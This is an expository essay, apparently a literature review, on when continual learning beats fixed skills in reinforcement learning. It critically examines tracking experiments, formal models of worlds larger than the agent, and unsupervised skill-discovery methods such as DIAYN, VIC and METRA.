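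There is some disagreement about whether tracking helps because the agent can't observe the whole state or because it can't represent it. *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* (2025) describes the 2007 result as showing the importance of tracking when the agent can't observe the whole state. That is true of the Black and White problem, where the agent sees at most one colour. But an agent that knew the layout and could store 20 numbers could keep a probability for each square, update them by a fixed rule after every move and look, and predict at least as well as any one-number tracker. In Go, both players see the whole board. In both cases, the agent can't represent everything relevant, whether or not it can see it.

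Tracking beats a fixed solution when no fixed rule within the agent's capacity is good enough everywhere, and the agent stays in one region long enough to learn about it and use what it learns. The agent also needs some feedback while it is there, as the agents that seldom looked at the colours showed.

### Video frames and mushrooms

Many standard tests fail the first of these conditions. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Atari games in one popular benchmark need only 128 bytes of working memory, while DQN, a well-known program that learned to play them, has more than 1.7 million adjustable numbers. Other tests fail the second condition, and *Remembering by Reconstructing* (2026) notes that most continual-learning benchmarks draw their test examples independently, so a model gains nothing by concentrating on the present.

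Videos do stay in one place for long stretches. In *Test-Time Training on Video Streams*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) took a model that had learned to outline and label objects in still photographs and ran it on three five-minute videos, shot as if by someone walking around. Before labelling each frame, their tracking version was trained to fill in hidden parts of that frame and the 15 before it, a span of 1.6 seconds. This training needed no labels. On a standard measure of accuracy, the frozen model scored 16.7 and the tracker 37.6. A third version was trained in the same way on every frame of a video before labelling any of them, and then used one set of weights throughout. It scored 33.6, although it had more data than the tracker.

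That last comparison is the two-room example on a much larger scale, but most of the improvement over the frozen model came from practising on each frame alone. A version that did this and then reset itself scored 35.4, and carrying information over from earlier frames added only 2.2 points. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the frames of a set of driving videos, the tracker did worse than the frozen model, as it does when the rooms alternate at every step.

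They also derived a bound on the loss from practising on the last *k* frames, which is proportional to

*k*²β²η² + σ²/*k*

Here η is the most one frame can differ from the next, β measures how sensitive the labelling task is to such differences, and σ² is the noise in using the practice task as a guide to the real one. A longer window averages out more noise but includes more outdated frames. The bound is lowest when *k*³ = σ²/(2β²η²), so if the scene changes twice as fast, the best window is about 37% shorter.

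*Forager* tests agents that collect mushrooms in a grid world and can see only a small area around themselves. In one experiment, two regions contain identical-looking mushrooms, and a hidden schedule changes which region and which colour are worth seeking every 250,000 steps. Tang and colleagues stopped two standard agents from learning halfway through, after 5 million steps. The agents' rewards fell, and they could then forage effectively only in the region they had been adapted to when learning stopped.

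Memory helped here too. Agents that also received a running average of their recent rewards did better, and the best learner had a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step. It performed almost as well as a search program that was given the location and value of everything. When it was frozen, it did better than the frozen agents without memory, but still much worse than when it was learning. The switches follow a regular schedule, so a recurrent network could in principle learn to anticipate them and then need no further learning, but this one evidently hadn't.

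One of the two standard agents, PPO, got steadily worse with each switch as it continued to learn. This problem is known as *loss of plasticity*, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn. In a harder version of the game, where rewards fluctuate constantly and a species dies out and is replaced once the agent has eaten 10,000 of its members, every agent's performance levelled off early. None matched a search program that had the same field of view but also had access to the current rewards.

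## Formal models of a world larger than the agent

The examples of the two rooms and the video frames show that an agent with too little memory can gain by never settling on a fixed solution. But these are single cases that a critic could call hand-picked. Several groups of researchers have looked for more general results by defining a world larger than the agent and proving what the agent can achieve in it. The earliest result discussed here is encouraging for small agents.

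### A small agent in an arbitrarily complex world

In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2022) put no limit on the environment's complexity. The next observation can depend on the entire history, and the environment never resets. The agent, however, is small and summarizes its whole history in a *situational state*, which is one of a finite number of labels. After every step, a fixed rule computes the next label from the current label, the action and the new observation.

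The agent stores an estimate of the expected return for each pair of a label and an action, and corrects the estimate as rewards come in. This is a version of *Q-learning*, a standard method of reinforcement learning. The estimates start high, and rarely tried actions get a bonus, so the agent keeps trying an action until it has good evidence that another is better.

Different histories can produce the same label, which is a weakness because the best return the agent could collect after taking a given action may depend on which history occurred. The *distortion* is the largest difference in best return between two histories with the same label and the same next action, for any planning horizon beyond a certain length. If the distortion is zero, the label contains all the information the agent needs.

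The theorem guarantees that, in the long run, the agent's average reward per step falls short of the best achievable by at most four times the distortion. The number of states in the environment doesn't appear in this bound or in the time the agent needs to reach it. That time depends on the numbers of labels and actions, and on how long it takes to measure the average reward of the best policy that uses only the labels. If a mistake can trap the agent forever, this measuring time may be infinite, in which case the theorem provides no guarantee.

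In a lemma that bears more directly on frozen skills, Dong and colleagues show that some policy based only on the label falls short of the best policy by no more than the distortion. That policy never needs to change, so the best frozen rule has a better guarantee than the agent that has to learn it. The size of the world alone therefore can't rule out a frozen policy. The shortfall depends on how much the labels leave out that affects the reward. But the lemma concerns a single reward function, and labels that suit one task may suit another badly.

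The paper's example is a service station that holds one customer at a time. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Slow service is free and has an even chance of finishing at each step, while fast service costs 50 cents and always finishes in one step. New customers come less often if any of the last dozen had to wait. The agent's label records only whether a customer is present, so it leaves out whether recent customers had to wait.

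Slow service throughout earns about 9 cents per step, and fast service throughout earns 50 cents, the best possible. Two simpler agents never moved away from slow service. One of them tried small increases in speed and measured the effect, but small increases don't help here. Even if the station chooses fast service half the time, a dozen customers in a row each finish in one step only about 3% of the time. The Q-learning agent eventually learned to do better.

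The best policy here is a fixed rule, "always fast", which works even though the agent can't see what makes it work. But the theorem doesn't explain this success. After one slow service, the station needs a dozen fast ones to restore its reputation, which takes about 120 steps instead of 12 and costs roughly $54. Two histories with the same label can therefore differ in value by about $54. The theorem's limit on losses is four times that difference, which is too large to be useful for a business that makes at most 50 cents per step.

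Dong and colleagues say that such bounds tend to be very weak. With the exact settings they analysed, the agent took a very long time to improve, and they had to smooth the settings to get good results. The planning horizon in the proof grows with the fifth root of time, so the agent needs about 100,000 steps to plan 10 steps ahead and 10 billion to plan 100 ahead. They also regard the fixed rule for updating the label as a limitation, since some advanced agents learn that rule too.

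### What it means never to stop learning

The service-station agent could stop learning once it had found its policy. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines the problems in which the best agents never stop learning. The definition starts with an *agent basis*, which can be any non-empty set of behaviours. A *learning rule* picks one member of the basis after every possible history. The basis *generates* an agent if some learning rule can reproduce everything the agent does by switching among the members.

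An agent *reaches* the basis if, after some history that can occur, it behaves like a single member of the basis forever. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) says more plainly that an agent stops learning when it permanently adopts one of the fixed behaviours. A *continual learning agent* never does so, and a problem counts as *continual reinforcement learning* if all the best available agents are continual learning agents.

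In the two-room example, suppose the basis consists of all constant predictions. No constant is best in both rooms, so every best agent keeps switching between 1 and 0, and the problem qualifies. If the basis also includes the rule "predict 1 in A and 0 in B", the best agent follows that rule from the start. The problem then no longer qualifies, even though the rooms and the agent are the same.

Abel and colleagues prove that, except in a special case, another basis generates the same agents but makes the problem ordinary. They also prove that every agent has infinitely many bases that generate it without containing it, so one can describe any agent as searching through some set of behaviours.

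They anticipate the objection that this makes the definition empty. They first conjecture that any definition of learning and convergence must rest on some arbitrary reference point. The better reply is that practical limits narrow the choice of basis. For a designer who can run a network of a certain size, the natural basis is the set of all possible settings of its weights, and the learning rule is gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting weights.

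A small experiment in the paper used a grid world with ten versions that differ in their walls and rewards. At each step, the world had a 0.1% chance of switching to another version, and the agent couldn't see which version it was in. Q-learning with a constant step size earned more on average than Q-learning with a step size that shrank to zero. As the paper notes, this is unsurprising. A version lasts about 1,000 steps on average, which gives the agent time to use what it learns.

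A behaviour basis, the set of stored policies from the first section, is one possible agent basis. If a problem is continual relative to it, no stored policy is optimal, so the basis doesn't cover the problem by containment. This follows almost directly from the definition. The basis may still cover the problem by combination, because the best agents in such a problem are the ones that keep switching among the stored policies.

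The switching rule may be fixed. Relative to a basis of two behaviours, "heat on" and "heat off", a thermostat is a continual learning agent because it keeps switching between them for as long as the weather varies, even though it doesn't learn in the ordinary sense. The definition therefore can't distinguish an agent that acquires new skills from one that applies a fixed selector to old ones. It also depends only on whether a fixed behaviour is exactly optimal, so a basis that falls short by a millionth fails just as one that falls short by half does. Abel and colleagues mention that one could define an approximate version.

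### Counting what an agent remembers

Abel and colleagues allow any kind of limit on the agent, while *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) focuses on computation. Its agent aims to maximize average reward over an endless life, using no more than a fixed amount of computation per step. The agent should remember something only if that helps with future decisions. Forgetting does no harm if the information will never matter again, and often does little harm if the agent can relearn it quickly, as people relearn how to fill in their tax forms each year.

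This choice of objective affects what "every task" can mean. No finite stretch of an endless life affects the average, so an agent that performs terribly for its first 10,000 steps can score the same as one that never errs, a limitation the monograph acknowledges. Likewise, failing at a task it meets only once doesn't lower a frozen agent's average. A fixed set of skills can therefore lose under this objective only if the tasks it doesn't cover keep coming up.

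The monograph proves that the information an agent stores limits how much its predictions can improve on uninformed ones. The limit applies to one prediction at a time, so it is not the theorem that the big world hypothesis needs. The delivery robot has 10,000 bits of memory, so knowing about doors can improve a prediction by at most 10,000 bits. Whether a door opens by pushing or pulling is a single bit, so the limit does not restrict how many doors the robot will get wrong.

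Another of its results separates two reasons for continual learning, a changing world and an agent's limited capacity. In this model, the agent sees noisy readings of a hidden quantity that drifts at random, and it keeps a running estimate with limited precision. The best step size is the same however little the agent can store. Even an agent with unlimited precision would keep adjusting its estimate just as fast, so the need for continual learning here comes entirely from the drift.

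In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) call for test environments in which an agent must keep learning because its capacity is limited. They criticise benchmarks such as Permuted MNIST, in which the agent reads handwritten digits whose pixels are shuffled differently for each task, because a new shuffle would surprise even an agent that remembers everything. They prefer environments that would eventually stop surprising an agent with unlimited memory but never stop surprising a limited one.

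The agent in this model only makes predictions. It combines its previous internal state with the latest observation to form a new internal state, which it uses to forecast the next observation. Its *capacity*, *c*, is an upper limit on the *mutual information* between its state and its history, which is the number of bits of information the state contains about what the agent has observed. Its error is the average gap between its forecast and that of an ideal observer that remembers the whole history. An unpredictable coin toss therefore adds nothing to the error, since the ideal observer can't predict it either.

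The first of two criteria for a big world is that extra capacity should always pay. An environment is *k-complex* if the lowest error possible with capacity *c* stays between two fixed multiples of

1/*c*^*k*

In a 1-complex world, ten times the capacity cuts the error to about a tenth. If *k* is ½, the same cut takes a hundred times the capacity. The idea comes from language models, whose error has fallen along curves of this shape as they have grown. In many classical statistical problems the error falls exponentially instead, so extra capacity soon makes little difference. The city with a million coin-toss doors isn't *k*-complex for any *k*, since a million bits of memory are enough to remove the error.

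The second criterion is that the best agent with limited capacity should never stop taking in new information. Kumar and colleagues make this a requirement for a simulator rather than deriving it from the size of the world.

### Forgetting and implasticity

Their main theorem splits the agent's error into two parts. *Forgetting* is useful information about the future that was in the agent's previous state but is in neither its current state nor the latest observation. *Implasticity* is useful information about the future that the agent failed to take in from an observation. Both concern the future, whereas the usual tests of forgetting measure how well an agent still performs on old tasks, whether or not those tasks will return.

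Suppose the delivery robot has room to remember only how one door opens and which door that is. It makes 20 deliveries to one door, then 20 to another, and keeps alternating forever. If it learns the first door and then stops learning, it lacks one bit of information on every delivery to the second. Its error averages 0.5 bits per delivery, all due to implasticity. If it overwrites its memory whenever the door changes, it lacks one bit only on the first delivery of each run of 20. Its error then averages 0.05 bits per delivery, all due to forgetting.

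But if the door changes at every delivery, the overwriting robot never has the answer it needs and its error rises to 1 bit. The frozen robot's error is still 0.5 bits, so it now does better.

Kumar and colleagues call an environment *non-stationary with respect to an agent* if observations never stop providing information about the future that the agent's state lacks. In such an environment, an agent that stops learning must have some implasticity, because it ignores all of that information. They conclude that an effective agent should never stop learning. The first step is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. An agent that keeps learning must forget some information to make room for more, and this forgetting may exceed the implasticity it avoids, as it does when the two doors alternate.

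The paper concedes elsewhere that a non-stationary environment may still have a best policy that converges, for example if all parts of the history are equally informative about the future. Replacing old information with a new observation would then be no better than ignoring the observation. The paper sets such environments aside because they "do not reflect reality".

The exception is broader than their example suggests and can occur in a world that meets their first criterion. Suppose a city has infinitely many coin-toss doors, numbered from most to least popular. Each delivery goes to door *n* with probability proportional to 1/*n*², independently of earlier deliveries. A robot with *c* bits does best to remember the answers for the *c* most popular doors. With 100 bits it lacks the answer on about 0.6% of deliveries, and with 1,000 bits on about 0.06%.

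This city is 1-complex, and no finite memory is enough for it. Every delivery to an unfamiliar door gives the robot information it could use later, so the city is non-stationary with respect to the robot. Yet once the robot has learned its *c* doors, it should stop learning, because any new door would push out a more useful one. Continual learning therefore can't improve on a frozen set of skills here, even though the frozen set doesn't cover every door.

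Learning would help if the deliveries came in runs, such as an unpopular street needing parcels every day for a month. The tracking experiments pointed to the same condition. These models have to assume it, because a world can be larger than the agent without having such runs.

### Rule 110

Kumar and colleagues illustrate their criteria with *Rule 110*, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At each step, a table with eight entries determines every cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Given an endless row and the right starting pattern, Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can. If an agent sees only part of an endless row, cells outside its view will always influence the part it sees.

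The experiment used a ring of 32 cells, and the agent saw 16 of them. A neural network had to predict those 16 cells between 1 and 16 steps ahead. The ring started as the number 1 in binary, ran for 100 steps, restarted as the number 2, and so on. Influence travels one cell per step, so at a horizon of 1 the hidden cells can affect only the two edges of the visible region. At a horizon of 8 or more, they can affect all of it.

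At the longer horizons, doubling the size of the network roughly halved its error, as one would expect in a 1-complex world. Some networks lost their ability to learn as training went on. At long horizons, they kept it only when trained with a method that pulls the weights back towards their starting values.

The halving applies to these networks but not to every agent of limited capacity. A fixed program with the eight-entry table built in could store the current row in 32 bits, the starting number in another 32 and the step count in 7. With those 71 bits, it could predict every cell without error and without learning anything. Kumar and colleagues accept that an agent with unlimited capacity could do something similar, but 71 bits is far less than the capacity of even a small network.

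Read literally, the paper's definitions give this version of Rule 110 an error of zero at every capacity. Nothing in it is random, so the whole history is known in advance and there is nothing to remember. The definition of capacity covers information about the past, but not the computation needed to use that information or any knowledge that a designer builds in. An endless row with a random hidden part would avoid the problem, but the experiment didn't use one.

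The experiment therefore shows that a simple world can be hard for a network that learns by gradient descent from its current observations. It is only weak evidence that such a world requires continual learning. If anything, it supports the case for simple solutions, since a few dozen bits and a short rule are enough.

### An agent made of cells

Limiting an agent's capacity by hand also leaves open the objection that a bigger agent would solve the problem. Lewandowski and colleagues avoid this objection by putting the agent inside the environment. They define a *universal-local environment*, which can carry out any computation and whose parts all change according to the same rule, based only on their neighbours.

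Their example is the *Game of Life*, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It is an infinite grid of cells that are alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. People have built working computers out of patterns on this grid. Lewandowski and colleagues use the game to show that such environments exist, and don't propose to build an agent there.

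In one formal model, an agent is an *automaton*, a machine with a finite number of internal states, that occupies a finite patch of cells in the environment. These cells hold its inputs, outputs and internal state. The environment's rule updates them, so the environment carries out all of the agent's computation. Since the patch is finite and the environment is not, the agent is always smaller than its world. A patch of 20 two-state cells has about a million possible states, so if its input never changes, the agent must start repeating itself within that many steps. Any finite patch has a limit of this kind, so there are always behaviours the agent can't produce.

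An embedded agent also has a minimum size, so it can't sense or change arbitrarily small parts of its world. The world may take several steps for each step the agent takes, in which case the agent perceives the world more slowly than it changes.

A bigger computer gives the agent more cells, but the agent always stays smaller than its world. The plate-and-handle rule, however, needs only a few cells, even on an infinite grid.

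### Agents that seek interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues get from a large world to a need for learning by giving the agent a goal based on its *interactivity*. They define this using *algorithmic complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a sequence. An agent's interactivity is the complexity of its future behaviour minus the complexity of that same behaviour given a record of its past. Behaviour includes both inputs and outputs. The table gives rough values for three agents that each produce 1,000 binary actions and receive no input.

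| Future behaviour | Complexity without the past | Complexity given the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same action every time | A few bits | A few bits | About 0 |
| 1,000 new coin tosses | About 1,000 bits | About 1,000 bits | About 0 |
| A repeat of the last 1,000 coin tosses | About 1,000 bits | A few bits | About 1,000 bits |

High interactivity thus requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from experience. Lewandowski and colleagues propose that interactivity measures an agent's ability to continually adapt its behaviour. They call this proposal a thesis to mark it as speculative and philosophical.

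The last row of the table is a problem for the thesis. A machine that plays the same recording of coin tosses forever has high interactivity, but it doesn't adapt to anything.

According to their Theorem 1, the highest interactivity an agent can achieve rises with its capacity, with a lower limit at a fraction of that capacity and an upper limit about equal to it. For the lower limit, they describe an agent that uses part of its memory to store its history and the rest to search possible futures by brute force.

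The proof of the upper limit seems to have a gap. It treats the agent as the source of all its behaviour, although the inputs come from the environment. If a tiny automaton received a repeating sequence of a million random symbols, its inputs alone would give it an interactivity far above its capacity. The proof holds for an agent that observes only its own actions.

Algorithmic complexity is not computable in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with prediction error. The agent has a predictor of its own future behaviour, which they run twice over a short imagined future, once with its weights frozen and once while it keeps learning. *Agent-relative interactivity* is the error of the frozen predictor minus the error of the learning one. The agent chooses actions that make this difference large, so it looks for experiences that it can't yet predict but could quickly learn to.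 The looping recording no longer scores well, because once the predictor has learned the loop, further learning doesn't reduce its error.

According to Theorem 2, an agent with this goal is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. The claim about learning is nearly true by definition. If the predictor stops learning, its two runs are identical and the difference is zero. If the policy stops changing, the agent's behaviour becomes regular enough for the predictor to learn, and the difference shrinks.

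The proof also covers automata, where "stops learning" means that the internal state never changes again. Such an agent can't remember which room it is in. Most frozen agents have fixed weights but a changing memory, so the result for automata doesn't apply to them.

The experiments had no outside world. At each step, the agent produced a list of 1,000 numbers, observed only that list, and tried to maximise its agent-relative interactivity. The predictor was linear, which means it computed weighted sums of its inputs. The policy was either a deep linear network, which stacks several layers of weighted sums, or a deep ReLU network, which also sets negative values to zero between layers. Most modern networks include a nonlinear step like this, and without one a network can represent only linear functions.

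The deep ReLU policy did worse than the deep linear policy, although its network was more expressive. The linear policy sustained its interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave, which a linear predictor could follow for a while but never learn permanently. The ReLU policy collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. Lewandowski and colleagues connect this with loss of plasticity. They also warn that their training method becomes unstable in deep networks, which may explain part of the difference. They tested networks of at most four layers and looked only ten steps ahead.

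Making the linear network wider helped a little, and making it deeper helped a lot. The paper describes this as a benefit of more capacity, but stacking linear layers doesn't enlarge the set of functions a network can represent, so the deeper network probably did better because it could change faster. That is useful to know about learning methods, but it doesn't show that a larger agent can store more of a big world.

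In this model, the agent needs to learn because of its goal, and most goals are different. A delivery robot is rewarded for opening doors, not for surprising its own predictor, and neither theorem shows that it would do worse with fixed skills. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent that can sustain a given level of interactivity may be able to learn any behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, including the behaviour that earns the most reward. Even if this is true, it concerns what an agent is able to learn, and an agent that had already learned the best behaviour for its task could still stop learning.

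## Skills discovered without a reward

When the tasks are not yet known, an agent can practise in its environment without a reward and collect skills that may be useful later. Researchers call this *unsupervised skill discovery*. One theorem about the most common method shows that the skills will generally not include the best policy for every task. Another shows that they still give the agent the best possible starting point for learning a new task.

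### Training a policy to reveal a code

Suppose the robot in the room of 100 cells is to learn four skills. Before each run it draws a *code*, a number from 1 to 4, and keeps it until the run ends. Its policy is a neural network that receives the code as well as the robot's position, so each code can produce a different behaviour. A second network, the *discriminator*, sees only the position and guesses the code. At each step, the robot's reward is

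log *q*(*z* | *s*) − log *p*(*z*)

Here *q*(*z* | *s*) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true code *z* when the robot is in state *s*, and *p*(*z*) is the probability of drawing that code, which is 1/4. With logarithms to base 2, the robot earns 2 if the discriminator gives the true code a probability of 1, 0 if it gives it 1/4, and less than 0 if it gives it less than 1/4. Both networks are trained at the same time, the discriminator to recognise the codes and the policy to reach states where its code is easy to recognise.

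This is the core of DIAYN, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Diversity is All You Need*. DIAYN also gives the robot a bonus for acting at random. This pushes the skills apart, because a robot moving at random near another skill's area will often wander into it. On a square grid, the best or very nearly the best solution is to divide the cells evenly, so that the robot wanders around a different quarter of the room with each of the four skills.

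Apart from the bonus, the robot's average reward is an estimate, usually slightly too low, of the mutual information between states and codes:

*I*(*S*; *Z*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *S*)

*H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the code before seeing the state. For four equally likely codes, it is 2 bits. *H*(*Z* | *S*) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the state.

The idea goes back to Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra's *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016). Their method, VIC, uses only the final state of each run. They wanted to find as many of the options open to an agent as possible, whatever its purposes, and described the result as universal knowledge that would help with many different tasks. In a grid world where the agent was sometimes pushed off course, 30 codes produced 30 options that ended in different small areas.

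VIC can also learn how often to draw each code. Eysenbach and colleagues found that VIC soon drew only a few codes, so only those skills got practice. DIAYN therefore draws every code with equal probability. With DIAYN, simulated robots learned to run, hop and do flips. On several standard benchmarks, one of the skills solved the task although the agent had never received the task's reward. But a four-legged, ant-like robot learned many curved paths and no straight ones. When the researchers used a two-legged runner's skills to imitate an expert, the runner could stand upright, flip and fall on its face, but could not do a handstand.

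They also proposed using the skills as starting points for further training, or having a controller choose a new skill every few steps. Both uses involve learning after the task is known.

### Policies as points, rewards as directions

In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) asked whether skills learned in this way provide coverage by containment, meaning that they include an optimal policy for every reward function. To make the question tractable, they studied an ideal learner that can have any number of skills, gets no bonus for randomness, and maximizes the mutual information exactly. They considered rewards that depend only on the state.

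To illustrate the geometry, suppose a robot starts on a landing between a west room and an east room. It can go west, go east or wait. At each step of waiting, it has a 50% chance of staying on the landing and a 25% chance of sliding into each room. Once it enters a room, the door locks behind it for good.

The *state distribution* of a policy is the share of its time that the robot spends in each state, with later times counting for less:

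*ρ*(*s*) = (1 − *γ*) × (*P*₀(*s*) + *γP*₁(*s*) + *γ*²*P*₂(*s*) + …)

*P*ₜ(*s*) is the probability that the robot is in state *s* at time *t*. With *γ* = 0.9, we can think of the robot's battery as having a 10% chance of dying at each moment, including the first. The state distribution then gives the probability that the battery dies while the robot is in each state.

| Policy | Landing | West room | East room |
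|---|---|---|---|
| Go west | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Go east | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Wait | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Each row is a point in a space with one coordinate per state. If the robot tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between two policies, its state distribution is halfway between theirs, and biased coins give the rest of the line segment. The achievable points therefore form a solid shape with flat sides, called a *polytope*. Each corner, or *vertex*, is the state distribution of a policy that never acts at random. Here the polytope is a triangle, with the three policies' distributions at its vertices.

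A reward function also has one number per state, so it is a direction in the same space. A policy's score is the sum of each state's reward times the time the policy spends there, which equals the policy's return times (1 − *γ*). The best policy is the one whose point lies furthest in the direction of the reward. A mixture of policies scores the weighted average of their scores, so it can't score higher than the best policy in it. Every point of the polytope is a mixture of vertices, so every state-based reward has an optimal policy at a vertex.

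Every vertex is also optimal for some reward. For example, if the robot gets a reward of 1 for being on the landing and 0 elsewhere, waiting scores 0.18 and the other two policies score 0.10. A set of skills that covers every state-based task by containment therefore needs a policy at each vertex.

### Why training misses some vertices

The mutual information can also be written as an average distance:

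*I*(*S*; *Z*) = Σ *p*(*z*) × *D*(*ρ*_z ‖ *ρ̄*)

Here *ρ*_z is the state distribution of skill *z*, and *ρ̄* is the average over all the skills. *D* is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

*D*(*ρ* ‖ *σ*) = Σ *ρ*(*s*) × log(*ρ*(*s*) / *σ*(*s*))

If a skill is closer to the average than some other policy, the learner can raise the total by using the skill less and the policy more. At the maximum, all the skills in use are equally far from the average, and no achievable policy is further away. Eysenbach and colleagues picture a circle around the average that passes through the furthest vertices. Vertices inside the circle get zero probability.

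If the robot on the landing goes west half the time and east half the time, its average state distribution is (0.10, 0.45, 0.45). Each of these two skills is 0.90 bits from that average, while waiting is only 0.04 bits from it. The mutual information is then 0.90 bits, the highest possible. Using all three policies equally would lower it to 0.61, so the learner never retains waiting as a skill. Even with a hundred codes, some would send the robot west and the rest east. A selector that chose between the two skills at every step couldn't make the robot wait either, because both leave the landing at once.

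The number of distinct skills also cannot exceed the number of states. In an environment with *n* states, the average has *n* coordinates that must add up to 1, which leaves *n* − 1 unknowns, and the radius of the circle is another. Each skill must lie exactly on the circle, so it adds an equation, and *n* equations are enough to fix all *n* unknowns. Any further vertex would lie on the circle only by coincidence, which the proof assumes does not happen. The robot in the room of 100 cells would therefore learn at most 100 distinct skills, although the number of vertices can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, which is 4¹⁰⁰ for that room.

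Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that an agent which only picks its best skill will fall short on a large number of reward functions. But the number of missing vertices doesn't reliably indicate how many tasks the agent falls short on, or by how much. Waiting on the landing is the best policy only if the landing's reward exceeds the better room's by more than five times the difference between the two rooms' rewards. If all three rewards are drawn at random between 0 and 1, this happens one time in 18. Even then, an agent that uses the better of its two learned skills loses at most about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem gives no such figures for larger environments.

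The landing has three states, and the robot could easily store all three policies. It misses one because of what its training maximises, so the missing policy is also not evidence that the world is too big for the robot. More memory wouldn't help, but a different objective might.

### The best place to start

The same paper proves that maximising mutual information is the right thing to do for a different purpose. Suppose the agent will have to adapt to a reward function that an adversary chooses after seeing the agent's starting point. The agent then moves to a new state distribution, and its total cost is

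(best possible score − score after adapting) + *D*(new distribution ‖ starting distribution)

The first part is its *regret*, the reward it still misses. The second is the cost of changing its behaviour.

The agent's loss is its regret plus the divergence of its final policy from its starting point. It can always move all the way to the best policy, which leaves only the divergence. The adversary can prevent any smaller loss. For any achievable policy, there is a reward function, the logarithm of the ratio between that policy's distribution and the starting one, for which stopping short gives at least as large a loss as going all the way. The adversary's best choice is therefore the policy furthest from the start, and the agent's best starting point is the one that minimises the distance to its furthest policy. By a classic result of information theory, that point is the average state distribution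 of the skills that maximise mutual information.

In the landing example, the robot gets the average by tossing a coin to choose between going west and going east. No policy is more than 0.90 bits away from this average. If the robot started from the policy of waiting instead, going west and going east would each be 0.94 bits away. If it started from going west, going east would be infinitely far away, because going west has zero probability of reaching the east room.

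The two theorems are compatible. The policies that training leaves out are closer to the average than the learned skills are, so reaching them from the average takes the least adaptation. Waiting is only 0.04 bits from the average, so a robot that can adapt loses little by not having stored it as a skill.

A frozen robot gets none of this benefit, because the average behavior is a good starting point for learning but often performs poorly on its own. If the robot keeps tossing the coin, it scores 0.45 on the task of being in the west room, half of what it would score by going west.

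The theorem also assumes a very powerful form of learning, in which the agent moves directly through the space of state distributions, in effect by one perfect step of natural gradient descent. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that this ignores how the agent would collect data, estimate where a policy leads, and change the policy's parameters. A real agent may need to explore for a long time to learn how to spend 8% more of its time on a landing. Eysenbach and colleagues also treat each skill as having its own parameters, although in practice all the skills share one network, which may be unable to produce some of the distributions.

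Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) raise another objection in *Task Adaptation from Skills*. Most practical methods, including DIAYN, start from one of the learned skills, not their average, so the theorem explains little about why those methods work. How well they adapt depends on how far the best policy for a new task is from the nearest skill. That distance tends to be smaller if the skills are well spread out, but maximising mutual information doesn't guarantee that they will be. In one of the paper's examples, which has three states, four vertices lie on the circle, but a learner with four equally likely codes reaches the maximum mutual information by placing two codes at one vertex and two at another, so it has only two distinct skills.

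### Finding every vertex

The incompleteness theorem applies to skills that maximise the mutual information between states and codes. A complete set of skills still exists, because a finite environment has finitely many vertices. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine called finding the smallest complete set the *vertex discovery problem*, and knew of no tractable algorithm that solves it exactly.

Two simple alternatives also fall short. One includes the agent's actions in the mutual information, but in an example with six vertices it found only three, as before. The other learns one policy for each combination of a state and an action, rewarding the agent only when that combination occurs. This fails for a task that accepts either of two states, because the agent should stay in whichever one it is already in, while every policy in the set tries to repeat a single combination.

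Yang and colleagues later found a procedure that, in theory, reaches every vertex. It learns one skill at a time, making each new skill as distant as possible from every mixture of the skills it already has. It measures this with the *Wasserstein distance*, which is based on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Replacing the divergence with this distance isn't enough, because a learner that still looks for the policies furthest from the average will miss the nearer vertices.

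Suppose the search on the landing has found going west and going east. Every mixture of the two puts a probability of 0.10 on the landing, while waiting puts 0.18 there, so waiting is at a positive distance from every mixture and becomes the third skill. Every achievable policy is then a mixture of the three, so the distance is zero and the search ends. The same reasoning works in general because a vertex is never a mixture of other points.

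The procedure needs one round for each vertex, and each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem exactly. This is feasible for three vertices but not for anything like 4¹⁰⁰. The set it finds contains no duplicates, but it can still be too large to store. Someone also has to define the distance between states, which Yang and colleagues say may require strong prior knowledge. For an agent with a limited number of skills, they prove upper limits on the average distance from a missing vertex to the nearest skill, and they note that spreading the skills further apart doesn't always reduce that distance.

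### Visiting more of the world

Most later work has the more modest aim of getting the skills to visit more states. Methods based on mutual information are often bad at this. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) explains that VIC penalises its agent for reaching a new state, because the discriminator hasn't yet learned to connect that state with any code. The discriminator also needs only a small difference to tell two skills apart, so a robot could make four skills recognisable by standing still in four different poses.

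Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, therefore reward distance as well as difference. They measure the distance between two states by the smallest number of steps it takes to get from one to the other. A network *φ* learns to place each state on a map with only a few dimensions, where states one step apart can be at most one unit apart. The code *z* is a direction on this map, and the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ is

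(*φ*(*s*′) − *φ*(*s*)) · *z*

In the 100-cell room, the map could be the floor plan, and a robot given the code "north-east" would then earn a reward for every step north or east. For a robot with legs, the map can represent where the body goes but not every position of every joint. Park and colleagues intend this limit. Covering the whole state space is infeasible in a complex environment, so they want a set of skills of limited size to cover as much of it as possible. Their method was the first of its kind to discover varied ways of moving for simulated four-legged and humanoid robots that see only camera images.

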